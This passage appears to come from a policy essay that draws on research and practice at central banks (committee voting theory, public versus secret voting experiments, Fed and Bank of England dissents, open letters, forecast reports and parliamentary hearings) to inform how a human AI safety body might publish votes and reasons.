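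| First member | Second member | Committees | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Expert | Non-expert | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Non-expert | Expert | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Non-expert | Non-expert | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The members agree in 10 committees, and the first member is an expert in 6 of those. An observer who sees agreement should raise her estimate that this member is an expert from 50% to 60%. The members disagree in the other 6 committees, and the first member is an expert in only 2 of those, so an observer who sees disagreement should lower her estimate to 33%. With only two members, she cannot tell which one was guessing and has to lower her estimate for both.

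If the observer initially puts the chance that a member is an expert at π, that estimate becomes π(1 + π)/(1 + π²) after the members agree and π/(1 + π) after they disagree. An initial estimate of 90% rises only to 94% after agreement but falls to 47% after disagreement. Eminent specialists recruited to a safety body may therefore have the most to lose from public disagreement.

Visser and Swank (2007) used this reasoning in *On Committees of Experts* to explain why committees like to show a united front. Once members know what the decision will be, both winners and losers look better if everyone appears to have supported it. An earlier version of the paper, Visser and Swank (2005), cites Schultz, a former vice-chairman of the Fed, who thought governors should argue in their meetings "but close ranks in public". It also cites Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, who said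 that a young, career-minded president with a family to feed tends to oppose the governors more moderately.

Keeping the votes secret does not solve the problem, because a committee can still look more competent by approving a change. In Visser and Swank's model, a risky project goes ahead only if both members vote for it. If the public sees only the decision, the numbers above give each member a rating of 60% after an approval and 45% after a rejection, which may have followed from a split. Members whose evidence conflicts ought to reject the project, but they will be tempted to approve it if

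λ × (0.60 − 0.45) > −p

Here p is the project's average value when the evidence conflicts, which is negative, so −p is the expected loss. The weight a member puts on her reputation is λ. If the expected loss is 2 points and a perfect reputation is worth 20 points more to her than a worthless one, approving gains her about 3 points of reputation, so she is willing to accept the loss. The public can foresee this and gives less credit for approvals, so in the model members with conflicting evidence approve less than half the time.

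These results depend on the observer never learning the truth. If she does, she can judge each member by whether they voted correctly. In the example, a correct vote would raise a member's rating to 67% and a wrong one would reduce it to zero, whatever the other member did. For a safety body, the truth is more likely to emerge after some decisions than after others. An accident can show that a member was right to vote against a release, but a member who voted against a refusal will probably never be proved right unless another company safely releases a very similar model.

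### Why members may dissent to stand out

Visser and Swank assume that committee members do not know how able they are. Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, assumes that they do, and finds that public votes can then encourage too much dissent. Anyone can vote for the option that observers already expect to be right, so doing so does little to demonstrate ability. Voting against it is risky for a member who is guessing but much safer for one who knows the answer, so able members start to vote against it too often in order to distinguish themselves.

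Levy also found that secret votes reinforce the voting rule's existing bias. A supermajority requirement, for example, already makes reform harder to pass, and members oppose reform more often when they vote in secret. Public votes remove this effect. With the right voting rule, however, secret votes can produce better decisions than public ones.

Both theories could apply to the same safety committee. A member reviewing an unfamiliar kind of model may have little idea how good her judgement is, and will feel safer voting with the majority. A colleague who designed one of the tests knows how well she understands it, and could gain from a conspicuous dissent.

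### Public votes in the laboratory

Outsiders rarely learn how much each member of a real committee knew. In an experiment, the researchers decide what each member knows, and they also know the right answer.

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, recruited 132 students in Zurich. In each of 20 rounds, two voters tried to work out whether a computer had picked a blue jar or a red one. Each voter had a 25% chance of being shown the jar's colour. Otherwise she saw one ball from the jar, which was little better than a coin toss because only 11 of the jar's 20 balls matched its colour. Voters knew which of the two they had seen. They reported a colour to each other in a straw poll, chatted for 90 seconds and then voted. Blue was the default, and the group chose red only if both voted for it.

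A third student, the observer, learned the true colour and estimated how likely the voters were to have been well informed. The voters' pay depended entirely on that estimate. The researchers compared three levels of openness. The figures below are the percentages of wrong decisions at each level.

| What the observer saw | When blue was right | When red was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
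| The decision and each vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The straw poll, chat and votes | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

Publishing only the votes produced almost the same results as letting the observer see everything, although Fehrler and Hughes had expected it to do no harm because voters could still pool their knowledge in private. With public votes, 19% of well-informed voters misled their partners by reporting the wrong colour in the straw poll, and another 5% kept quiet. Under secrecy, none did either. A well-informed voter could now earn a good rating from her own vote alone, so she lost nothing when the group got it wrong.

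When the observer could also read the chat, four-fifths of the voters who described their knowledge claimed to be well informed, and about half of those claims were false. Under secrecy, a poorly informed voter always deferred to a partner who claimed to be well informed and had reported the other colour. When everything was public, she did so only 47% of the time.

The differences in the overall error rate are small compared with their uncertainty. The change in the kind of error is much clearer. Public votes roughly halved the mistakes in which a group wrongly abandoned the default, and nearly doubled those in which it wrongly kept the default. If a safety committee needs a unanimous vote to release a model, refusal is the default, and public votes might mean fewer dangerous releases and many more needless refusals. If it needs a unanimous vote to block a release, they might have the opposite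 effect. The designers of a safety body should therefore choose the voting rule and the publication rule together. (In Levy's theory it is secrecy that protects the default, perhaps because her members cannot talk to one another before they vote.)

### Biased members and uninformed members

The Zurich voters had no personal stake in red or blue, but members of a real committee often prefer one outcome. Publicity may do more good in those cases.

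Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2022), in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, put 216 undergraduates in Bologna into committees of three, which chose between blue and yellow over 30 paid rounds. In each round, a member had an even chance of learning the right colour and otherwise learned nothing. Members could vote for either colour or abstain. The computer assigned each member a favourite colour. A correct group decision paid each member 10 points, and a decision for a member's favourite colour paid that member an extra 1 point in the weak-bias sessions or 14 in the strong-bias ones.

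To represent reputation, the researchers paid each member when her own vote was correct, with 9 points in the "public" sessions and 1 point in the "secret" ones.

| Correct group decisions | Secret | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Strong bias, all rounds | 66.5% | 77.8% |
| Strong bias, last five rounds | 64.8% | 83.3% |
| Weak bias, all rounds | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Weak bias, last five rounds | 88.9% | 76.9% |

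When the bias was strong, public voting restrained members who knew the right answer but preferred the wrong one. They voted correctly 79% of the time in the public sessions and 41% in the secret ones. When the bias was weak, the problem was uninformed members, who would have helped the group most by abstaining and leaving the choice to informed colleagues. Half of them abstained in the secret sessions, but only 22% did in the public sessions, where a lucky guess was well rewarded. With weak bias, the overall difference between public and secret sessions was not statistically significant, but it was in the last five rounds.

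The "public" votes had no audience. Instead, the researchers paid more for a correct vote, which assumes that an audience rewards accuracy, though a real one may reward loyalty. Mattozzi and Nakaguma themselves cite theoretical work in which public voting makes committees more vulnerable to interest groups, since a lobbyist can check whether a member voted as promised. An AI company could likewise check a safety body's named votes when deciding whom to hire. Publishing only the vote count would make this much harder, except when a unanimous result reveals how each member voted.

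The case for named votes is therefore stronger on a committee whose members have obvious interests, such as one with seats for industry and campaign groups. If the members are neutral but some know much more than others, the committee should at least make it respectable to abstain.

### How observers treat doubt

Publishing reasons along with votes gives outsiders more to judge members by, and members can adjust what they say. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested this with 282 participants in Rotterdam. Half sat on two-member committees and half evaluated them. A committee could reject a project and neither gain nor lose points, or approve it and either gain 110 points or lose 120. Each member had a two-thirds chance of having reliable information but did not know whether she had it.

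The researchers varied two conditions. In some sessions, part of the members' pay depended on how competent the evaluators thought they were. In some, the members also told the evaluators how confident they were in the decision, on a five-step scale from "very doubtful" to "very confident". The evaluators judged the members before learning how the project had turned out.

When ratings affected pay, 71% of members' statements were "very confident", compared with 28% when ratings did not. The share expressing doubt fell from 8% to 3%. Members were right to expect that confidence would raise their ratings. Even when evaluators had reason to suspect exaggeration, they rated a "very confident" member about 22 points out of 100 higher than a doubtful one. Approving the project raised a member's rating by only about 3 points.

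Many members let the evidence influence these statements, and evaluators who saw the statements learned more about the members' ability than those who saw only the decision. Visser and Swank's theory predicted that evaluators would ignore the statements, because anyone can claim to be confident. Members whose pay depended on their ratings also approved no more projects on conflicting evidence than the others did, though the theory predicted they would.

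In this experiment, concern for reputation distorted what members said much more than what they decided. A safety body that publishes how confident its members are should expect them to exaggerate their confidence. The body could reduce the temptation by requiring every member to name the weakest part of the evidence, so that nobody stands out for admitting a doubt.

### Secret votes that might leak

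Secret voting depends on committee members not to leak. *Committee Decision-Making under the Threat of Leaks* (Fehrler and Hahn, 2020) describes an experiment with 270 participants in groups of five. In each group, three experts advised two decision-makers on a project that could go ahead only if both decision-makers consented. The project might harm everyone, or it might benefit one decision-maker's side by more than it hurt the other's. Two experts each shared one side's interests, and the third wanted the best overall result. Each expert had an even chance of learning the truth about the project. An expert who learned it could show it to the other experts or withhold it, but could not lie.

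The researchers assigned 90 participants to each of three sets of rules.

| | Secrecy | Secrecy with possible leaks | Full transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts shared what they knew about a worthwhile project | 68% | 53% | 52% |
| The project went ahead once they had shared it | 53% | 19% | 6% |

When leaks were possible, at least one expert leaked in nearly half the rounds, often to stop a project that would hurt her own side. The possibility of a leak reduced sharing about as much as full transparency did.

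The experiment is a weak argument for secrecy in a public authority. Secrecy helped worthwhile projects largely because the losing side did not find out in time to veto them, and people outside a laboratory would reasonably object to that. Secrecy also had statistically clear overall benefits only when the typical project was a good one. But the finding about sharing matters for any body that promises its members confidential votes. If members expect a colleague to talk to reporters, they will be guarded anyway, and the public will have to rely on whatever that colleague chooses to reveal.

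### Dissent at the Fed and the Bank of England

Few votes at the Fed are dissents. Dissents made up 8% of all policy votes from 1966 to 1996, according to a count cited by Visser and Swank, and only about 4% from 1994 to 1997, according to figures from Swank and colleagues. Two earlier studies cited by Iaryczower and colleagues found far more disagreement in Greenspan's meetings than in the official votes.

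Governors in particular almost stopped dissenting between the end of 1994 and 2013. Wayne Angell and Lawrence Lindsey had twice dissented together in 1993 in favour of higher rates, and John LaWare dissented alone in December 1994, according to *Fed holds rates steady as a governor and president dissent together* (Gioino, 2026). After that, Edward Gramlich dissented in 2002 and Mark Olson in 2005. The regional presidents continued to dissent, and Thomas Hoenig of Kansas City did so at all eight meetings in 2010.

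Votes were public throughout, so the cause probably lies elsewhere, perhaps partly in the release of the transcripts and Greenspan's private talks with governors. A governor who dissents also opposes a chair she works with every day, while a Reserve Bank president works at a separate bank with her own staff.

Governors have recently begun to dissent again. In April 2026 Stephen Miran dissented because he wanted a rate cut, while three presidents, Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, dissented because the statement's wording implied that cuts were coming. A vote count without names or reasons would have grouped all four together, although Miran's position was further from that of the other three than from the majority's.

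In the 10–2 vote in October 2026, Cook dissented for the first time since she joined the board in 2022. Gioino describes the vote as the first since 1992 in which a governor and a regional president dissented on the same side, but Gramlich and Robert McTeer, then president of the Dallas Fed, both voted for a cut in September 2002. Laura Ullrich, an economist formerly at the Richmond Fed, told Gioino that Hammack's vote did not surprise her, because she had heard Hammack explain her views at a conference two weeks earlier, but that Cook's surprised her more.

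President Trump wanted lower rates, so Cook's vote is hard to explain as an attempt to protect her job. The published vote does not reveal whether she was responding only to inflation, which had reached 3.7%, or also wanted to show that she would not give in.

Dissent is much more common in Britain. In *Preferences or Private Assessments on a Monetary Policy Committee?* (2014), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Carlos Velasco Rivera found at least one dissent at about 60% of meetings in roughly the MPC's first twelve years. The MPC expects each member to vote for the rate she thinks best, whereas an FOMC member with a small objection will often vote with the chair and save her dissent for a serious one. The gap therefore does not show that British members disagree more. A safety body would have to tell its members which convention to follow, or outsiders would not know how serious an objection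 a dissent reflects.

### Votes as forecasts

Dissents can also help outsiders predict the next decision. Petra Gerlach-Kristen (2004), in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?*, measured how far the average vote differed from the rate that the committee adopted. For the November 2025 decision the calculation is

(5 × 4% + 4 × 3.75%) / 9 − 4% = −0.11 percentage points

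The negative result points towards a cut. The MPC did cut its rate to 3.75% in December, again by 5–4, after Bailey changed his vote. One example proves little, but Gerlach-Kristen found that the measure helped to predict rate changes in the MPC's early record, even after accounting for what financial markets already expected.

In *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy*, Roman Horváth, Kateřina Šmídková and Jan Zápal (2012) extended the test and found that votes helped to predict policy in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Sweden as well as in Britain. In their simulations of different kinds of committee, votes were informative when members judged the economy independently, on imperfect evidence. If everyone follows the chair, the average vote always equals the decision, so nobody can learn anything from it.

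Outsiders can do this calculation without knowing who cast each vote. Australia's vote count from March 2026 also gives −0.11, which they can work out because the central bank stated the rate each side wanted. A safety body could therefore publish a count without names, giving developers some idea of how close a decision was without exposing individual members to pressure. The count would probably predict later decisions less reliably than it does for interest rates, because rates usually move in a series of similar steps, while each new model brings different evidence. Still, a company whose model the committee refused by 4–3 has more reason to try again with better safeguards than one refused 7–0.

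### What a low dissent rate shows

A committee may vote unanimously because the evidence is clear or because nobody wanted to object. The published result looks the same in both cases, but the vote is much weaker evidence in the second.

Unanimous votes are weaker evidence when members copy each other, as the earlier example of 16 two-member committees shows. When the members vote independently, on average they agree in 10 committees and are right in 9 of those. If the second member always copies the first, all 16 committees agree but only 12 are right, because each decision rests on one person's judgement. A unanimous decision is therefore right 90% of the time with independent members and 75% of the time with a copier. An outsider who sees only the votes might trust the second kind of committee more, since it never splits.

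Groupthink and the conformity effect can both lead members to copy one another, so a dissent rate near zero should worry the designers of a safety body at least a little. But they should not set a target for dissent, since members could meet it with objections they don't hold.

A better check is for each member to write down her provisional view of a model and seal it before the discussion starts. The body could later publish the spread of these views without names. If members often start out divided and always end up unanimous, either the discussion is unusually persuasive or some of them are giving in. The body could also check whether dissents become more common when test results conflict. If they don't, the members are probably not voting independently. Some drug and nuclear regulators also let their staff put disagreements on record, which provides a further check.

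### Nine reasons for one vote

Signed explanations show disagreement even among members who voted the same way. In November 2025 Catherine Mann and Bailey both voted to hold the rate at 4%. The Bank of England had published a scenario in which inflation stayed high and another in which weak spending brought it down faster. Mann treated persistent inflation as her central case, while Bailey thought the weak-spending scenario more likely. Dave Ramsden and Alan Taylor both voted for a cut, but Ramsden accepted the Bank's main forecast and Taylor rejected it as too optimistic about the economy.

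Some members also read the same evidence differently. The Bank's staff had analysed whether changes in the labour market might keep inflation high. Huw Pill and Clare Lombardelli used this analysis to argue for caution. Sarah Breeden said there was no conclusive evidence of this effect, and Ramsden found little support for it in the data.

Lombardelli and Taylor also disagreed about which mistake would be easier to correct. Lombardelli argued that the committee could always cut later if the economy weakened, whereas reversing a cut would damage its credibility. Taylor saw an immediate cut as insurance against a slump, and thought the committee could still pause if inflation picked up. Members of a safety committee will often face a similar disagreement, over whether to release a model now and tighten the conditions later, or hold it back now and relax the conditions later. Developers and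 legislators would find the members' published reasons more useful than a 5–4 vote count.

Unlike the participants in Rotterdam, several members publicly admitted doubts. Megan Greene, who voted to hold, wrote of "huge uncertainty" about the rate that would neither stimulate the economy nor slow it. Members had a paragraph to explain why they were unsure and why they still voted as they did, instead of a scale on which to rate their confidence.

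The paragraphs are short, and members write them knowing that traders and journalists will read them closely. They mostly defend a position and rarely describe how the member arrived at it. Ramsden's is a partial exception. He wrote that the staff's analysis of how people form inflation expectations had persuaded him that the effect on wages would be modest, so outsiders can identify that evidence and examine it themselves.

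## Inflation reports, open letters and questioning by legislators

A signed paragraph in the minutes gives one member's reasons for one vote. It is too short to include the evidence behind the vote, and the member writes it long before anyone knows whether the vote was right. The Bank of England therefore also publishes a reasoned report, a document giving the evidence, judgements and uncertainties behind a decision. If inflation moves too far from the target, the Governor must write to the Chancellor to explain why. A parliamentary committee can question the Governor and his colleagues about the votes, the report and any such letter.

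### One forecast that went wrong

In February 2026 the MPC voted 5–4 to hold its rate at 3.75%, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). The committee expected inflation to fall to around the 2% target from April.

The law requires the Bank to report every quarter on its recent decisions, on inflation and on how it expects to meet its objectives. Bernanke (2024) pointed out in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* that the law does not explicitly require a forecast. The MPC regularly publishes a three-year forecast anyway. This lets outsiders measure how far outcomes differ from what the Bank expected, which they could not do if the Bank only promised to bring inflation down.

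War in the Middle East then restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and pushed up energy prices. Inflation rose to 3.3% in March, more than one percentage point above the target, so the government's rules required the Governor, Andrew Bailey, to write an open letter. The rules, set out in HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, have him publish the letter with the minutes of the next MPC meeting, so that the committee has time to decide on a response. He writes again after three months if inflation is still more than one percentage point from the target.

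The Treasury asks for five things. In his letter of 30 April, Bailey (2026) answered some of them much more fully than others.

| What the Treasury asks for | What Bailey wrote |
|---|---|
| Why inflation missed the target, and the outlook | Energy directly added 0.3 points, services inflation was 4.5%, and staff expected overall inflation of 3.3% in the third quarter |
| What the committee is doing about it | Holding the rate at 3.75% and standing ready to act |
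| How long the return to target should take | "The medium term", with no date |
| The trade-off between inflation and output | A list of factors that the committee considers, without the weight it gave them |
| How this meets the government's objectives | A summary of those objectives |

Bailey gave the price of petrol before and after the war began, and disclosed that the projection for the third quarter was 1.4 points higher than in February. He was vaguer about the committee's own choices, and didn't make clear whether "medium term" meant one year or three, or how much unemployment the committee would accept to return inflation to target sooner. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, replied in HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026) the same day, which left no time for a second round of questions.

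The main strength of the open letter is that the Bank can't choose when to explain itself, because the statistics office measures inflation and the government sets the threshold. But a good threshold is hard to set in advance. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean, who later joined the Bank, estimated that inflation would be more than a percentage point from target perhaps 40% to 60% of the time, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). In fact, the first letter took ten years to arrive.

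Letters have been frequent recently. Inflation was 3.8% when Bailey (2025) wrote in September 2025 and 3.2% when he wrote in December (Bailey, 2025). After the April letter, he wrote again in September 2026 because inflation had been 3.1% in August (Financial News, *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%*, 2026). Letters this frequent may become routine. A safety body would also need a trigger that it could not avoid by redefining it. One possibility is an outside investigator's finding that a released model had caused a kind of harm the body had judged unlikely.

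Bailey sent a copy of his April letter to Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines the work of the Treasury and the Bank. The government had suggested this in its 2024 instructions to the MPC, published by the Bank of England (2024). The MPs can ask about matters outside the five headings. They can also ask Bailey to put a date on the medium term and, if he declines, to explain why.

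### What a good report contains

The Bank redesigned its quarterly report after a much larger failure. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021. In July 2023 the Bank's directors asked Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chair, to review its forecasting. He and his team held about 60 interviews and compared the Bank with six other central banks. The others had made similar errors, and he concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable. He was more critical of the Bank's outdated software and models, and of how heavily it relied on a single central forecast to explain its decisions.

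Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, wrote that Bernanke's report exposed deep-seated failings despite its diplomatic language, and they identified others. The Bank accepted all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. Lombardelli (2024), in *Managing the present, shaping the future*, her first speech as deputy governor for monetary policy, admitted that parts of Bernanke's review made uncomfortable reading.

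A good report states its assumptions and whether the body believes them. The Bank's forecast assumes that its own interest rate will follow the path that financial markets expect. If traders expect three cuts but most MPC members think one would be enough, the published forecast shows the inflation that would follow three cuts, and readers may mistake it for the committee's own prediction. Bernanke wanted the MPC to warn readers clearly whenever it disagreed with such an assumption. A safety body would mislead people in the same way if it reported that a model was safe as long as its safeguards stayed in place but doubted that they would.

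Readers also need to know whose forecast it is. The Bank used to present its forecast as the MPC's "best collective judgement", but Bernanke found that nobody had defined the phrase. The Bank now starts from a staff proposal and publishes a projection that a majority of the MPC considers a reasonable baseline. This claim is weaker but easier to defend, because a member who disagrees can explain why in her own paragraph.

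For many years the Bank showed the uncertainty in its forecasts with fan charts, which surround the forecast with shaded bands of decreasing likelihood. Bernanke recommended dropping them because they had weak conceptual foundations and the public paid them little attention. He suggested that the Bank describe the main risks in words and publish its record of past errors. A reader who knows that a bank's two-year forecasts have typically missed by 1.5 percentage points can judge how far to trust the next one.

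A scenario can show readers what the committee would do if its forecast went wrong, which a range doesn't. It changes one or more assumptions and follows the consequences through to the decision. At the launch of the new report, Bailey (2025) explained in *Monetary Policy Press Conference* that interest rates might have to be higher in its persistent-inflation scenario and lower in its weak-spending one. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2025) also included boxes analysing particular questions, such as the risk of a sharper rise in unemployment. If unemployment later rose, readers would have some idea how the committee might react.

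Most central banks prepare several forecasts, but fewer than half publish them, according to a survey in Central Banking's *Monetary Policy 2025* (2025).

Scenarios also help to compare the consequences of possible mistakes. In November 2024, as Lombardelli described, the Bank's staff worked through three accounts of why inflation was falling, then asked what would happen if the committee set rates to suit one and another turned out to be true. A safety body could do the same for a model whose safeguards might prove weaker or stronger than its tests suggest.

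The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), published in January as the first of a planned series, examines the Bank's past forecast errors. The staff estimated what the Bank would have forecast if it had known later energy prices. They found that energy accounted for around half of the error in the inflation forecast at the 2022 peak, and that other global factors explained most of the rest. These shocks could not fully explain why inflation then stayed high, when medium-term forecasts were repeatedly too low. The staff also found that the Bank had overpredicted unemployment since 2015. They published their code so that outsiders could check the work.

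This method helps to separate bad luck from bad judgement. After an accident involving an approved model, a safety body could similarly ask whether its testers would still have approved the release if they had known about the attack that caused the accident. The body was unlucky if the attack was new, but its testers missed something if researchers had already described it.

The Bank's staff found that none of the alternatives they tried would have beaten the Bank's forecasts over the past decade. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also judged the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate by common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors. But comparing forecasters does not expose a mistaken belief that they all share. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* suggests that the Bank probably relied too heavily on the assumption that households and businesses would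 keep expecting low inflation. Bernanke thought that, to the extent that poor methods were to blame, most central banks shared the weakness.

### Does openness make a central bank more credible?

A central bank is credible if people believe it will do what it has promised. Credibility affects inflation directly, because workers who expect prices to rise by 2% will usually accept smaller pay rises than workers who expect 5%.

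British inflation has averaged 2.5% since the Bank became independent in 1997, compared with 7.3% over the previous thirty years, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). Openness can't explain all of the fall, because the Bank gained control of interest rates at the same time and inflation also fell in most other rich countries.

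Nergiz Dincer and Barry Eichengreen scored 100 central banks on Eijffinger and Geraats's fifteen questions. In *Central Bank Transparency: Where, Why, and with What Effects?* (2007), they found that inflation varied less in countries with more open central banks, though the effect was relatively weak. Their 2014 update again linked openness to steadier inflation. They then revised the index with Geraats, and in *Trends in Monetary Policy Transparency* (2022) the three extended it to 112 central banks and to 2019, finding that central banks had continued to become more open.

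Countries that choose openness differ from others in ways that could also produce steady inflation. Dincer and Eichengreen found that the more open central banks tended to be in countries with stable political systems and well-developed financial markets. A bank that has already brought inflation under control also has less to fear from publishing its forecasts. And countries often reform their central banks after a bad period, when inflation is likely to improve anyway. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan tested this last possibility in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2004) by comparing 20 rich countries, seven of which had adopted inflation targets. Countries that adopt targets usually start publishing forecasts too. Inflation fell further in those seven, but it had started higher, and the advantage disappeared once Ball and Sheridan allowed for this.

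Studies of expectations are somewhat more favourable. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Inflation Targeting* (2004), by Andrew Levin, Fabio Natalucci and Jeremy Piger, examines forecasts of inflation six to ten years ahead. When average inflation over the previous three years rose by one percentage point, forecasters raised these predictions by roughly a quarter of a point in countries without a formal target and hardly changed them in countries with one.

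The British record suggests that a report alone can't win investors' trust. The Bank of England began publishing its *Inflation Report* in 1993, while politicians still set interest rates. Bond prices imply that investors' long-run inflation expectations fell by about half a percentage point when the government announced the Bank's independence in 1997. The reports had presumably explained policy well enough, but investors did not trust the politicians making it.

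Central banks' published forecasts also seem to bring private forecasts closer together. Michael Ehrmann, Sylvester Eijffinger and Marcel Fratzscher studied twelve advanced economies in *The Role of Central Bank Transparency for Guiding Private Sector Forecasts* (2012). Forecasters disagreed less after a central bank announced a numerical target or published its own forecasts, although each further step towards openness had a smaller effect.

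Financial markets react strongly to what central banks say about the future. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (2005), Refet Gürkaynak, Brian Sack and Eric Swanson separated the effects of the Fed's rate changes from those of its hints about later changes. The hints accounted for at least three-quarters of the movement in five- and ten-year bond yields that Fed announcements could explain. A large reaction shows that investors are listening, but they would also react to a statement that turned out to be wrong.

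The best evidence about households comes from an experiment, which avoids the problem that countries with open central banks differ from others in other ways too. In *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (2022), Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber gave randomly chosen information to nearly 20,000 Americans. People who read the Fed's full statement changed their expectations about as much as people who learned only its inflation target. Those who read a news article about the Fed's meeting changed theirs about half as much. Most of the public may therefore gain little from a longer report. The extra detail is mainly for specialists, who can find mistakes in the report and tell everyone else.

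### When people rely too much on an official statement

Forecasters who agree may all be correct or may all be copying the central bank. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) showed how such copying could do harm.

In their model each person wants to judge the economy correctly but also wants to match what others do, like a trader who needs to sell to someone else next week. She has some private information, and she hears the central bank's announcement. The announcement is useful to her in two ways, because it contains evidence about the economy and because she knows that everyone else has heard it too. The weight she gives it is

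α / (α + (1 − r)β)

α is the precision of the announcement and β is the precision of her private information. Precision is one divided by the variance of the errors, so higher precision means smaller errors. The parameter r measures how much she cares about matching others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (nothing else matters). If r is 0, the formula becomes α / (α + β), which is the weight justified by the evidence. As r rises, she relies too much on the announcement and too little on her private information. Matching others doesn't benefit society as a whole in this model, because one person's gain is another's loss.

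The table shows the result when r is 0.75 and private information has a precision of 1.

| Precision of the announcement | Weight it deserves | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | – | – | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 67% | 89% | 0.41 |

A poor announcement increases the error by a third, while a good one reduces it a great deal. In general, making an announcement slightly more precise does harm only if

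α / β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right side is positive only when r is above one-half, that is, when people care more about matching others than about being right. Its maximum is 1/8, when r is 0.75.

Lars Svensson, who later became a deputy governor of the Riksbank, made this point in a 2006 comment on the paper. In the model, a public signal does harm only if it is less than one-eighth as precise as private information, which means its typical error must be nearly three times as large. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank with a large research staff, and concluded that the model supports transparency.

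The one-eighth limit applies to a body that already makes announcements and could improve them slightly. A body deciding whether to publish at all faces a stricter test. In the table, publishing is worse than silence if the announcement is less than half as precise as private information. If r were close to 1, the announcement would have to be almost as precise as private information to be better than silence.

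Central banks probably pass this stricter test too, but a new safety body might not. For instance, it might spend a few days testing a model that a hospital has been trying out for months. If the body published the scope of its tests along with its verdict, the hospital's managers could see which of their uses it had not tested.

### Three legislatures

At the 2014 press conference on the Warsh Review, the journalist Chris Giles argued that accountability also means the public asking questions. He asked whether the Bank of England would give up its exemption from freedom-of-information requests about monetary policy. Mark Carney, then Governor, described the further documents the Bank would release but did not say whether it would give up the exemption (transcript, Bank of England, *Publication of the Warsh Review and the Bank's Response*, 2014).

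Legislators have more power than journalists to insist on an answer, but it varies between countries.

| | British Treasury Committee | US Congress | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually answers | The Governor and several other MPC members | The Fed chair | The ECB president |
| How often | Usually after each quarterly report | Twice a year, before a committee of each chamber | Four times a year |
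| How members ask | A small committee with time for follow-up questions | In the House, five minutes for each member | A few minutes for each speaker, including the answer |
| Formal power | Questions new MPC members but cannot veto them | Can change the Fed's mandate, and the Senate confirms governors | Gives opinions on appointments but cannot change the mandate |

Britain's arrangement suits a committee whose members vote as individuals. At the November 2025 press conference, Bailey told reporters that he and his colleagues were there to discuss the collective decision, not their own paragraphs in the minutes. MPs can still question members about their individual views. As Bernanke noted, each MPC member is responsible for her own vote, and Parliament calls individual members to testify.

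Congress has the strongest powers of the three, since it can rewrite the Fed's mandate by ordinary law. But the House committee has more than fifty members, and each gets five minutes, which is barely enough for one difficult question. The Fed chair also speaks for all the policymakers, so a dissenting governor or regional president seldom has to defend her vote.

The European Parliament, which questions the ECB in hearings known as the Monetary Dialogue, has the weakest powers. The ECB's mandate is in a treaty, which can be changed only if every member state agrees. The Parliament tries to compensate by commissioning papers from outside economists before each hearing. However, the political groups share out the speaking time, so a member who asks a question often cannot follow it up.

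### Do hearings produce a real exchange?

Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey, a political scientist at the London School of Economics (LSE), has studied whether legislators and central bankers respond to one another's arguments or just take turns speaking. For *Deliberating American Monetary Policy* (2013), she used software to analyse the language of FOMC meetings and congressional hearings from 1976 to 2008, and interviewed participants. She found that FOMC members used several strategies to persuade one another, while members of Congress, who had political considerations in mind, were relatively passive about the details of monetary policy.

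Her research also influenced what the Bank of England publishes. According to LSE's *Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, Warsh drew on her evidence to resist the Treasury Committee's wish for transcripts of the MPC's whole discussion.

She then studied British hearings in *Nonverbal Contention and Contempt in U.K. Parliamentary Oversight Hearings on Fiscal and Monetary Policy* (2017), coding the facial expressions of MPs, peers and witnesses during the 2010–15 Parliament. Anger and contempt were more common when MPs questioned ministers about taxes and spending than when they questioned central bankers. Hearings in the House of Lords, whose members don't stand for election, were more relaxed than those in the Commons. The central bankers tended to look conciliatory in both.

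These results suggest that legislators can talk more constructively with an unelected expert than with a political rival. A safety body's members might benefit too, at least until AI regulation divides the parties. But a calm hearing can also be undemanding, and facial expressions reveal little about whether the witness answered well.

There is better evidence that legislators ask about the right subjects. Nicolò Fraccaroli, Alessandro Giovannini and Jean-François Jamet analysed hearings of the Bank of England, the ECB and the Fed from 1999 to 2019 in *Central Banks in Parliaments* (2020). The topics depended mainly on the central banks' legal objectives. The tone became more negative when inflation was further from its target, as it should if legislators are judging performance. It also became more negative when the economy was more uncertain, which was not necessarily the central bankers'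 fault.

Hearings don't give financial markets much news. In *Do Financial Markets React to Bank of England Communication?* (2007), Rachel Reeves and Michael Sawicki found clear reactions to the MPC's minutes and the *Inflation Report*, but weaker evidence of any reaction to testimony in Parliament. Legislators may be more interested in past decisions than in the next one, so a hearing that tells markets little hasn't necessarily failed.

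### What questioning can add

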